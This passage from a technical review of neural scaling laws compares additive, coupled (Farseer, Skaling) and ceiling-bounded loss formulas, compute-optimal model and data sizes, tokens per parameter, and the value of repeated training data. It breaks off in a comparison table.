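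| Parameters | Fall in loss, 2020 formula | Fall in loss, additive formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 0.12 | 0.25 |

In the 2020 formula, the smaller model is already close to its plateau and gains a third as much as the larger one, while in the additive formula both gain the same amount. These patterns can be compared across the two columns, but the loss levels are not strictly comparable because the texts, the tokenizers and the meaning of D differ. The image classifiers of Zhai and colleagues followed the pattern of the 2020 formula.

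The contours are more alike. The sum in the brackets is constant along a contour of the 2020 formula, as is the sum of the model and data terms along a contour of the additive formula. Both sums consist of one falling power of N and one falling power of D, so both formulas give L-shaped contours with a rounded corner. The corner is sharper in the 2020 formula because the powers in its sum are larger (0.74 and 1, compared with 0.34 and 0.28). The 2020 formula's elasticity of substitution is between 0.50 and 0.58, against about 0.76 for the additive formula, so data and parameters replace each other less easily.

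The outer exponent of the 2020 formula changes the loss on each contour but not the contour's shape. A contour map without labeled losses therefore cannot show whether the benefit of data depends on model size.

Most of the difference between the exponents for model size, 0.076 and 0.34, comes from the floor. With unlimited data, the additive formula has a slope on log-log axes of 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion, and the 2020 exponent of 0.076 lies between these values.

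The two formulas conflict for very small models. With a thousand parameters and unlimited text, the additive formula gives a loss of about 40, which is worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary. The 2020 formula gives a plausible 6.6. The high loss isn't a failed prediction, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained no models that small and their formula doesn't apply there.

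### Deriving the best use of compute

The additive formula became popular partly because it gives the best N and D for a compute budget C in a few lines. The cost of training is

C = 6ND

since each token takes about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network (a multiplication and an addition) and about four on the way back, when training works out the corrections.

With C fixed, choosing N also determines D, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves a function of N alone:

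L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the model term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−α·A·N^(−α−1) + β·B·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At the best point, a 1% increase in N therefore lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in D. Replacing D by C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

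N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

With the printed constants, the exponents are 0.45 for N and 0.55 for D, so ten times the compute means 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. When N and D grow this way, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^(−0.15). The paper reports exponents of 0.46 and 0.54, which come from the unrounded constants. The first method gave 0.50 for both, and the second gave 0.49 and 0.51.

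The exponent for the growth of N has the data exponent, β, in its numerator, and the exponent for the growth of D has the model-size exponent, α. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) remarks that OpenAI's preference for larger models seems at first to contradict its own exponents, since the loss fell faster with data than with model size. The two are consistent because, if a small increase in data is enough to shrink the data penalty, more of the budget is left for parameters.

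Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two recommendations at a budget of 10^21 operations. They trained a model with 2.80 billion parameters, about the size recommended in their own study, and one with 4.74 billion, about the size recommended in OpenAI's. The smaller model ended with the lower loss. The two studies' recommendations differed mainly because the researchers counted parameters and set up training differently.

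*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes the additive formula is correct and uses it to compare the two recommendations. With the printed constants, following OpenAI's recommendation takes about 1.3 times as much compute as the best allocation to reach the same loss at 10^21 operations, and about seven times as much at Chinchilla's budget. The second figure depends on the formula holding far beyond most of the runs used to fit it.

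### Tokens per parameter

The ratio of the best D to the best N summarises the path in one number. This ratio is the same at every budget if α and β are equal, and rises slowly with compute if α is larger, as in the printed fit. The ratios below follow from the model sizes and token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues published for each method.

| Parameters | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 (formula) |
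|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 175 billion | 21 | 25 | 69 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

The well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the first two methods, not from the formula printed in the same paper. With the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula also gives about 20. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) also found 20 to be nearly optimal for models trained on the Pile. By comparison, GPT-3 had 1.7 training tokens per parameter and Gopher had 1.1.

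Such large differences in the ratio can have little effect on the loss. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the printed formula predicts the lowest loss with 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter instead of Chinchilla's 20. That loss is only 0.007 lower than the one it predicts for Chinchilla. Because the loss changes so little near its minimum, the best ratio is hard to locate.

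### What a single line leaves out

A developer who cares only about the loss at the end of training, and can choose N and D freely, needs only the best point for each compute budget. These points form a line across the grid, and the loss along that line gives a single curve against compute, which takes far fewer runs to measure than the whole grid. The Cerebras team, for instance, trained models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, all at 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted only the loss against compute.

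The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget, and it doesn't show how much more compute other ratios need. A developer may want a smaller model because it will be cheaper to run for years afterwards. The additive formula gives the extra compute needed to train such a model to the same loss. With the printed constants, a model half the best size needs 21% more compute, and one a quarter of the best size needs 2.9 times as much. Below about a tenth of the best size, no amount of data is enough. These proportions are the same at every budget. Kaplan and colleagues found a similarly small increase near the best size with their formula for training steps, in which models from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size need at most 20% more compute.

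The line also hides how much of the loss comes from limited size and how much from limited data. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show this by setting D = kN in the additive formula. If the two exponents are equal, the model and data terms merge into one:

L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))/N^α

Runs on the line determine only the sum in brackets. If α is 0.3 and k is 20, for example, A = 400 with B = 400 gives almost the same losses as A = 200 with B = 891, and no number of runs at this ratio could distinguish them. At 200 tokens per parameter, however, the loss above the floor is 26% higher with the first pair than with the second. When the exponents are close but not equal, the terms can in principle be distinguished, but small measurement errors can greatly change the estimates of A and B.

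### Which formula later work uses

Most later work uses the additive formula. Barkeshli and colleagues list five later papers that do and remark that nobody has adopted the joint formula from 2020, but *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law studies, lists a 2021 paper by Gordon and colleagues that used it. That survey and *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) list more papers from 2023 and 2024 that use the additive formula. *Practical Scaling Laws* treats it as the standard reference for compute-optimal training. Several newer formulas, including those for repeated data, keep its three terms and change what goes into them.

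The additive formula is practical because it has a floor, each term has a plain meaning, and the best N and D follow from a short calculation. The calculation also works when the terms are not strictly additive. Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the model and data terms to a power k before adding the floor, which makes the benefit of data depend on model size again. The power does not change the shape of the contours, so the equations for the best N and D stay the same, but the fitted constants change, and so do the recommended sizes.

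## Whether model size and data size act independently

In the additive formula, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed this, citing theory. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested the assumption on dense grids of language models. Most found that larger models gain more from extra text, but they disagree about what this means for planning a training run.

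### A test with four runs

Take two model sizes and two amounts of text, and train a model for each of the four pairs. Suppose the losses come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 3.00 | 2.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.60 | 2.30 | 0.30 |

An additive formula has the form L = E + f(N) + g(D). Along a row, E and f(N) stay the same and cancel, so the fall in loss depends only on g and must be equal in both rows. The first three losses therefore fix the fourth at 2.40. A measured loss of 2.30 contradicts every additive formula, whatever functions f and g are. The size of the contradiction is the double difference:

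2.30 − 2.60 − 2.80 + 3.00 = −0.10

The mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, is the same comparison for very small steps. Differentiating an additive formula with respect to D leaves g′(D), which does not contain N, so differentiating again with respect to N gives zero. A negative value means that larger models gain more from extra data and that extra parameters help more when there is more data.

This test does not require an estimate of the floor, which cancels out. It must use the loss rather than its logarithm, because the logarithm of an additive formula is not additive.

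In practice, the evidence has to come from a pattern across the whole grid, because random variation between runs can hide the effect in four neighbouring runs. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a small language model with several random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 in the loss. A double difference combines four runs, so its standard deviation is twice as large, about 0.005. In the example, the double difference is −0.10 for tenfold steps. For steps of √2, a common spacing in dense grids, it would be only about −0.002, too small to detect in a single set of four runs.

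N and D are complements even in the additive formula, so independence in this sense does not mean that one can easily replace the other.

Among the large image classifiers of Zhai and colleagues, the largest network gained far more from extra images than the smallest, so model size and data size clearly did not act independently. The interaction between the two is smaller in language models, and researchers needed far more training runs to find it.

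### Farseer: a learning curve for each model size

The largest of these experiments is Farseer, from the Chinese company StepFun and several universities. For *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 language models, using roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Their main grid has 21 model sizes, from 201 million to 6.4 billion parameters, each trained on 11 to 18 different amounts of text. They measured the loss in bits per character, which divides the total cross-entropy by the number of characters instead of tokens.

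For each model size, they subtracted the loss at √2·D tokens from the loss at D tokens. If the additive formula were right, the differences from all 21 sizes would lie on a single curve. They did not, because the differences depended on N as well as D. For any one model size, however, they fell along a nearly straight line on log-log axes. Each size therefore has its own learning curve, a plateau plus a power law:

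L = U(N) + B(N)·D^(−β(N))

Rosenfeld and colleagues reached a similar expression in 2019, with coefficients and exponents that could vary, then simplified it by making them constants. Farseer does not make that simplification for the data term. To describe how U, B and β change with N, the Farseer team tried combinations of simple functions and chose exp(a·N^c + b) for all three. Each function has three constants, so the formula has nine.

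The values below follow from the printed constants. The last column is approximate, because rounding in the constants affects it.

| Parameters | Plateau, U | Coefficient, B | Data exponent, β | Fall in loss from 10 to 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.54 | 840 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 1 billion | 0.45 | 120 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 6.4 billion | 0.35 | 18 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Extra text lowers the largest model's loss more than the smallest model's, even though the data exponent halves between the smallest and the largest model. The exponent gives only the fraction of the data penalty that more text removes, and the largest model starts with a larger penalty. At 10 billion tokens, the penalty is about 0.15 for the largest model and 0.06 for the smallest, so removing a smaller fraction of it still lowers the loss further.

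Li and colleagues tested the formula on six runs outside the grid. Its average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive formula. One run used a model with 25.1 billion parameters, almost four times as many as the largest model in the grid, and the formula's error on it was 0.47%.

The formula is hard to fit. When the team fitted all nine constants at once, the errors were about ten times as large as with their step-by-step method, even after more than 30,000 optimization runs from different starting values. U also falls to zero as N grows without limit, so the formula, like the 2020 one, can describe the loss only over a limited range.

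### Skaling: one extra exponent

Videau and colleagues wanted a simpler way to let model size and data interact. Their Skaling formula adds one constant to the additive formula, an outer exponent k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the additive formula. The outer exponent comes from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula, but here the exponents inside the brackets are free.

To find the mixed derivative, call the sum in the brackets u. The derivative with respect to N is

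∂L/∂N = −k·u^(k−1)·αA·N^(−α−1)

Only the factor u^(k−1) contains D. Its derivative with respect to D is −(k−1)·u^(k−2)·βB·D^(−β−1). The two minus signs cancel, which gives

∂²L/∂N∂D = k(k−1)·u^(k−2)·αA·N^(−α−1)·βB·D^(−β−1)

Every factor except k − 1 is positive, so the mixed derivative is zero when k = 1, negative when k is between 0 and 1, and positive when k is above 1. When k is below 1, more data makes u smaller, which makes u^(k−1) larger, so extra parameters lower the loss by more.

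A more obvious way to add an interaction would be a fourth term, G·N^(−μ)·D^(−ν). The mixed derivative is negative only if G is negative, but a negative term raises the predicted loss as it shrinks toward zero with increasing N. On the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues found that this term would shrink more slowly than the ordinary model term, so the formula would eventually predict that enlarging a model trained on little data makes it worse. Ajroldi and colleagues rejected the same term for the same reason. The outer exponent avoids this problem because, when k is positive, the predicted loss always falls as N or D grows.

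### Evidence from two grids

Videau and colleagues fitted the formulas to the published Farseer runs and to their own grid, SK-Grid. In both fits k was well below 1, at 0.41 for Farseer and 0.31 for SK-Grid. When they fitted only a low-compute subset of each grid, k was 0.45 for Farseer and 0.31 for SK-Grid.

The errors of the additive fit are small in the middle of the grid and reach several percent near the corners, with opposite signs at neighbouring corners. Plotted as a surface, they form a saddle, as expected when a fit omits an interaction. If larger models gain more from data, an additive fit reflects only the average gain, so its predicted loss is too high where N and D are both large or both small, and too low where one is large and the other small. Li and colleagues had seen part of this pattern, with additive predictions too low for small D and too high for large D.

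The team also estimated the mixed derivative of the Farseer surface by fitting small curved patches to neighbouring runs, without choosing a formula first. The derivative was non-zero across the grid and mostly negative.

The interaction is modest, though. Ten times as much data made the effect of an extra parameter about 35% stronger, and ten times as many parameters made the effect of an extra token about 17% stronger (calculated from measured slopes of 0.13 and 0.07). The effect of an extra parameter depends far more on how many parameters the model already has than on the amount of data. This helps explain why the additive formula looked adequate for so long. On both grids, the formula explained more than 99% of the variation in loss among held-out runs inside the fitted range.

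### How well the three formulas predict

For each grid, Videau and colleagues held out some runs inside the fitted range, runs with larger models, runs with more data, and a few runs with both. The table gives the average error in percent.

| Held-out runs | Farseer runs: additive | Farseer runs: Farseer formula | Farseer runs: Skaling | SK-Grid: additive | SK-Grid: Farseer formula | SK-Grid: Skaling |
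|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | 0.77 | 1.73 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 2.37 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 4.13 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 4.45 | 0.58 |
| Both | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 3.98 | 0.70 |

Skaling has the lowest error in every comparison, usually by a factor of two or more. The fall from 5.17% to 0.70% on SK-Grid is the most striking result, but it comes from only three runs. On the corresponding seven Farseer runs, which include models of up to 25 billion parameters, the three formulas are almost equal. The evidence for extending one axis at a time is stronger, because those tests on the Farseer grid use 36 and 66 runs.

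The Farseer formula does much worse here than in its own team's tests, probably because of how it was fitted. Li and colleagues had warned against fitting all nine constants at once, but Videau and colleagues did so because the step-by-step method needs evenly spaced amounts of data and the held-out runs leave gaps. They also tried the original method and found it no better within the margin of error, except for runs with more data, where it matched Skaling.

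In another test, the two coupled formulas were much closer in accuracy. Videau and colleagues fitted all three formulas to the Farseer runs that used less compute and predicted the 112 that used the most. The average error was 0.60% for Skaling, 0.80% for the Farseer formula and 2.34% for the additive formula. The size of Skaling's lead over the Farseer formula therefore depends on the fitting method and the choice of test runs, while the additive formula is clearly worse than Skaling on both grids.

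### Fits by other teams

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used the Skaling formula before it had that name. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, they studied distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output probabilities of a "teacher" model, and used the formula to predict the teacher's loss and the loss a student would reach with ordinary training. In a footnote, they report that leaving all the exponents free gave a significantly better fit and better extrapolation than the restrictions in the 2020 and 2022 formulas. They suggest that their method for setting the learning rate across model sizes may be the reason, but they do not report a systematic comparison.

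Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, adopted the formula for transformers and for xLSTM, a modern recurrent design. Their 672 runs range from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and from 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Some models were trained on as many as 2,200 tokens per parameter, far more than in most grids. The outer exponent improved the fit there too.

The closest thing to an independent check comes from OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models. Ajroldi and colleagues trained six sizes of transformer, from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. For each pair of model size and data size, they tried at least 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size and kept the best result, because poor settings at the edges of a grid could make model size and data size appear to interact.

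The additive fit again failed at the extremes, with errors that rose with D for small models and fell with D for large ones. The Skaling fit gave k = 0.41, the same as on the Farseer runs. Its typical error on the held-out 1.7-billion-parameter models was 0.0056, compared with 0.0174 for the additive formula. Repeated runs of a small model differed by about 0.0027, which leaves little room for further improvement at this scale. The team cautions that it is unclear whether such fits hold for much larger models.

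Researchers have also begun to use the formula outside language. *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026) fits both this formula and the additive one to models that generate records of particle collisions.

### Where the additive formula does about as well

The interaction is much weaker in two other sets of runs. For the original runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, Videau and colleagues found k = 0.77. Inside the fitted range, the average error was 0.63% for the additive formula and 0.61% for Skaling. The additive formula was slightly better for larger models (1.16% against 1.28%), and Skaling was slightly better for more data (0.51% against 0.63%). These runs, which made the additive formula popular, therefore provide little evidence against it.

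The other set consists of models trained on computer code. For these, k was 0.77 on the full grid and 0.90 on the low-compute subset. Both formulas predicted the held-out runs to within 1% on average when fitted to the full grid, and to within 2% when fitted to the subset. Skaling's errors were somewhat smaller in both cases.

The additive formula did less well on code models trained with more compute. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted the additive and Farseer formulas to 117 runs, apparently the same ones. The average errors within the grid were similar, at 1.03% and 0.82%. They then trained three models with more compute than any run in the grid. All three used about the same compute but very different amounts of text per parameter:

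| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Error of the additive formula | Error of the Farseer formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 20 | 0.257 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| 2.27 billion | 150 | 0.254 | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 1.34 billion | 424 | 0.259 | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The additive prediction was too high every time. So even when model size and data size interact only weakly within a grid, an additive prediction can be clearly wrong outside it. But part of the gap may come from the fitting, because the additive fit by Videau and colleagues missed held-out code runs inside the grid by only 0.28% on average.

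It is unclear why k varies so much, because both the texts and the training methods differ. Videau and colleagues note that poor training settings can hide or distort an interaction, and that the original Chinchilla runs used a different method of choosing settings than their own grid did.

Liu and Gore defend the additive formula on other grounds. They expect it to become accurate for large, well-trained models, where interactions are small corrections that matter less and less. Their version of the formula, which fixes both exponents at 1/3, fits the Farseer runs well. But Liu and Gore leave insufficiently trained runs out of such fits, and an interaction shows most clearly in unbalanced runs, including large models trained on little text. Their result therefore does not rule out an interaction in unbalanced runs.

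### The coupling and the floor

Wherever k falls below 1, the fitted floor falls too:

| Runs | k | Floor, additive fit | Floor, Skaling fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK-Grid | 0.31 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Farseer | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.41 | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Code | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.77 | 1.91 | 1.85 |

(The floors are comparable only within a row, because the texts and the measures of loss differ.)

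With unlimited data, the Skaling loss above the floor falls with model size N as N^(−αk). On the Farseer runs, α is 0.32 and k is 0.41, so the combined exponent is 0.13, compared with 0.27 in the additive fit. Because the Skaling loss above the floor falls so slowly, it is still large at the biggest measured sizes, and the floor must be lower to give the same total loss there.

A curve may thus flatten because the loss is nearing a floor or because the remaining penalty is falling slowly. Only runs close to the floor could show which explanation is right, and none of the runs in these grids come that close. Videau and colleagues therefore do not take a floor of 0.03 to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable.

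The reported margins of error do not reflect how much the estimated floor depends on the choice of formula. Across repeated fits to different parts of the Farseer data, the floor varied by only about 0.01 in the additive formula and 0.02 in Skaling, but the two formulas' floors differ by 0.42.

Poorly determined floors also explain part of the additive formula's bad predictions. Videau and colleagues refitted both formulas to differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels the floor, and estimated the floor afterwards. On the seven largest Farseer runs, this cut the additive formula's error from 2.46% to 0.79% and Skaling's from 2.32% to 1.55%, making the additive formula more accurate. On SK-Grid, the additive formula's error fell only from 5.17% to 3.67%, while Skaling's fell to 0.41%. The additive formula's error also rose from 1.98% to 2.61% on Farseer runs with more data, so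 its success on the seven largest runs may be partly luck.

The evidence for an interaction still holds, because the mixed derivative does not depend on the floor. But k is a poor measure of the interaction's strength, because its value would change if the floor did.

### Tokens per parameter: rising or falling

Adding the outer exponent changes the fitted constants in the equations for the best N and D, but not the form of the equations. On SK-Grid, α rises from 0.34 to 0.73 and β from 0.31 to 0.63. The corner of each contour becomes sharper, so an unbalanced choice of N and D is more wasteful. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also changes.

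For the Farseer runs, the two teams recommend opposite things. Li and colleagues conclude from their formula that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute. They consider the usual ratio of 20 right only for budgets of about 10^20 to 10^21 operations. Videau and colleagues find that the best ratio falls. In Skaling, it changes with compute C as

D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β))

On the Farseer runs, α is smaller than β, and the reported exponent is −0.11. Two estimates that did not assume a formula gave −0.14 and −0.15. With these three exponents, each tenfold increase in compute would lower the best ratio by 22% to 29%. The additive formula, fitted to the same runs, gave a slight rise, with an exponent of 0.03.

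When extrapolated, these small exponents lead to very different recommended ratios of data to model size. For a budget of 2 × 10^25 operations, the additive fit gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while Skaling and the two formula-free estimates give between 20 and 40. That budget is about 5,000 times as large as the largest run in the grid, so neither recommendation deserves much confidence.

Li and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 used high ratios, in line with their formula. This is weak support, because developers also choose small models to save on running costs. The two formula-free estimates are better evidence for a falling ratio, at least within the grid. However, the loss changes very little near the best ratio, so small errors in the measured slopes can shift the estimated optimum far. Liu and Gore, using the same runs, get a constant ratio because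 they give N and D the same exponent.

The direction also differs between datasets. On SK-Grid, α is larger than β, so under the same Skaling formula, the optimal number of tokens per parameter increases with compute. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the model design.

For code, both the additive and the Farseer formula predict that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute. Luo and colleagues trained three models at their large budget, where the Farseer formula gave a best ratio of 150 tokens per parameter and the additive formula gave a similar value. The model trained at 150 had the lowest loss. Loss was about 1.2% higher at 20 tokens per parameter and about 1.9% higher at 424. This confirms that code needs far more than 20 tokens per parameter at that budget, but three runs at one budget cannot show whether the best ratio rises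 with compute.

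## Random guessing, overfitting and repeated data at the edges of the surface

The grids used to fit the coupled formulas consist mostly of language models trained for a single pass over plenty of text. Near the edges of the surface, a network has almost no data, almost no parameters, or far more parameters than its data can support. The coupled formulas also go wrong there, but the problems are easiest to see in the additive formula.

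The formula's predicted error grows without limit as model size N or data size D shrinks, instead of levelling off near the random-guess level. It also never rises with N, although large networks can overfit, as they did on UCF101. Finally, the formula can't account for repeated data with a single D. Counting only distinct examples wrongly implies that a second pass through the data changes nothing, while counting every example processed wrongly implies that a second pass helps as much as new data.

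### A formula with a ceiling

Christopher Bryant and Hao Liu, of the company Arena Physica, proposed a replacement in *Practical Scaling Laws* in May 2026. It keeps N and D and adds T, the total number of examples processed, counting repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

The quantity h is the sum of three penalties:

- Undercapacity, a/N^α, is the familiar penalty for a small network.
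- Undertraining, b/T^β, shrinks with every example processed, whether new or repeated.
- Overfitting, c·N^γ/D^δ, grows with the network and shrinks with the number of distinct examples. It does not depend on T.

The fraction h/(1 + h) limits the loss to a ceiling, L₀. When h is small, the fraction is almost equal to h and the loss is close to a plain sum. At h = 1, the loss is halfway between the floor E and L₀, and it approaches L₀ as h grows further. With a single pass through the data (T = D), a small h and little overfitting, the formula reduces to the additive one.

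L₀ is the loss from guessing uniformly among K possible answers, which is ln K, so it needs no fitting. For text, ln K is probably too high, as the 2019 fits by Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest.

L is the lowest loss on held-out data at any point in training. Early stopping keeps the network from that point instead of the final one. Extra passes over the data can therefore never raise L, though using a larger network can raise it.

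The fitted constants for CIFAR-100 show the terms at work. For a ResNet with 982,000 parameters that has processed 1.68 million images, the undercapacity penalty is 0.058 and the undertraining penalty 0.024. The rest depends on how many of the images were distinct:

| Distinct images | Passes | Overfitting penalty | h | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3,360 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 4.33 |
| 6,310 | 266 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 2.23 |
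| 50,000 | 34 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.03 |

Guessing randomly among 100 categories gives a loss of 4.61, so the network trained on 500 images has learned very little that carries over to new images. Without the ceiling, the same constants would give it a loss of 57.

### The best network size for a fixed dataset

Suppose D is fixed and training can go on for as long as it helps. The undertraining penalty vanishes, which leaves

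h = a/N^α + c·N^γ/D^δ

The first term falls with N and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−α·a·N^(−α−1) + γ·c·N^(γ−1)/D^δ = 0

Solving for N gives the best size:

N* = (α·a·D^δ / (γ·c))^(1/(α+γ))

The loss increases with h, so N* also minimises the loss. With limited compute, the best model size first grows with the budget, as in the additive formula, and then levels off at N*.

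The fitted constants give an N* of about 490,000 parameters for 6,310 CIFAR-100 images and about 13 million for all 50,000, which is beyond the largest network in the experiment (7.5 million). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the minimum is visible in the measurements. With all 60,000 images, the best size was about 250,000 parameters, while the largest network had 74 million.

Loss climbs slowly as model size increases past N*, the best size. With 6,310 images and unlimited training, the formula gives a loss of 2.19 at N* and 2.35 at 7.5 million parameters. As N grows without limit, so does the overfitting penalty, and the loss approaches the random-guess level. Bryant and Liu include this among the limits a formula should satisfy, but with their constants, a network trained on those 6,310 images would need about 7 × 10^16 parameters to get 90% of the way from the floor to random guessing.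 That is about nine billion times as many parameters as the largest network they trained.

The limit also depends on γ being above zero. The fitted γ is 0.107 for CIFAR-100 and 0.109 for MNIST, but 0.032 for TinyStories and 0.000 for a physics task. When γ is zero, the overfitting term only adds a second penalty for limited data, and enlarging the network never increases the predicted error.

### Tests on nine grids

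Bryant and Liu trained four kinds of network, using only about 206 GPU hours in total. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with as few as 10 images, ResNets on CIFAR-100, and small transformers on TinyStories with up to about 5,000 passes through the text. They trained the fourth kind on Darcy flow, a physics task in which the network predicts fluid pressure in porous ground from a map of how easily fluid passes through the ground.

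They also refitted five published sets of language-model runs. Two come from Hoffmann and colleagues and the Farseer team. In the other three, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues repeated text up to thousands of times, Samir Gadre and colleagues trained models on up to about 640 tokens per parameter, and Tomer Porian and colleagues used a training schedule in the style of OpenAI's 2020 study.

For each grid, they held back about a tenth of the runs, either those with the most compute or those with the most distinct data, and predicted them from the rest. The table compares their formula with the best of five other formulas in each test. The errors are in units of log loss, so an error of 0.08 means predictions were typically off by about 8%.

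| Grid | Most compute: best rival | Most compute: Bryant and Liu | Most data: best rival | Most data: Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.295 | 0.127 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.121 | 0.078 |
| Darcy flow | 0.195 | 0.169 | 0.209 | 0.171 |
| TinyStories | 0.079 | 0.183 | 0.062 | 0.056 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.046 |
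| Gadre and colleagues | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.033 |
| Farseer | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The new formula had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 tests. The exceptions were the TinyStories runs with the most compute, where even the additive formula did better (0.167), and the MNIST runs with the most data. Some of the wins are weak evidence. For instance, each test on the runs of Gadre and colleagues uses only four held-back models.

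Four of the five published grids contain no repeated data, so we learn little about overfitting from the formula's success on them. On the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, the overfitting term mostly acts as a second power law in D. On the Farseer runs, the term probably helps because its mixed derivative with respect to N and D is negative. The bend of h/(1 + h) works in the same direction, so the formula contains an interaction between N and D that the additive formula lacks.

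On Bryant and Liu's own grids, removing the overfitting term worsened the formula's predictions the most, followed by forcing N and D to share an exponent. Removing the ceiling worsened them only slightly. On the published language grids, a shared exponent improved the predictions, which suggests that those runs can't determine all eight constants.

### What a repeated token is worth

The first widely used formula for repeated text came from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They replaced D in the additive formula with an effective amount of data. If each pass through a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, the total value is a geometric sum, as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) sets out. For R passes it comes close to

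D′ = D·(1 + R*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*)))

where R* is a fitted constant. If R* were 15, four passes would be worth 3.7 times the original text in new tokens, 40 passes would be worth 14.9 times, and no number of passes would be worth more than 16 times. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, in a later revision of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), read the 2023 fits as a maximum gain of between 3 and 15 times. Muennighoff and colleagues treated surplus parameters in a similar way, with an effective N that also levels off.

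The work made developers more willing to repeat data, and they took from it the rule that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text. But it used the same R* for every model and corpus. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and fitted R* as a power law in model size and distinct tokens per parameter. At 20 distinct tokens per parameter, their fit gives an R* of about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million. They conclude that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters near the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should be trained with fewer repeats.

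In these formulas, effective data is never less than D, so a repeated run cannot end up worse than a single pass. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated runs with runs of the same model on new text. Some of the repeated runs also had a single-pass counterpart on the same text, but about a quarter of these ended with a higher loss than the single pass, which the formulas do not allow.

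In experiments on models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, a second pass over the training text was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a new one after about 2.7·(T/N)^0.24 passes, where T/N is the number of processed tokens per parameter. This is 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300.

### Adding a penalty for repetition

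Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, let the loss rise. They give repeated tokens full credit in the data term and then charge for the repetition separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β + P·(R − 1)·N/D

P is the only new constant. The penalty grows with each extra pass, with the size of the model, and as the amount of distinct text shrinks. A fuller version has four new constants and gives these three quantities separate exponents. In fits to runs with up to 16 passes, each extra pass did more harm than the one before.

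| Formula | Can more passes raise the loss? | Can a larger model raise the loss? | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | No | No | 5 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | No | No | 7 |
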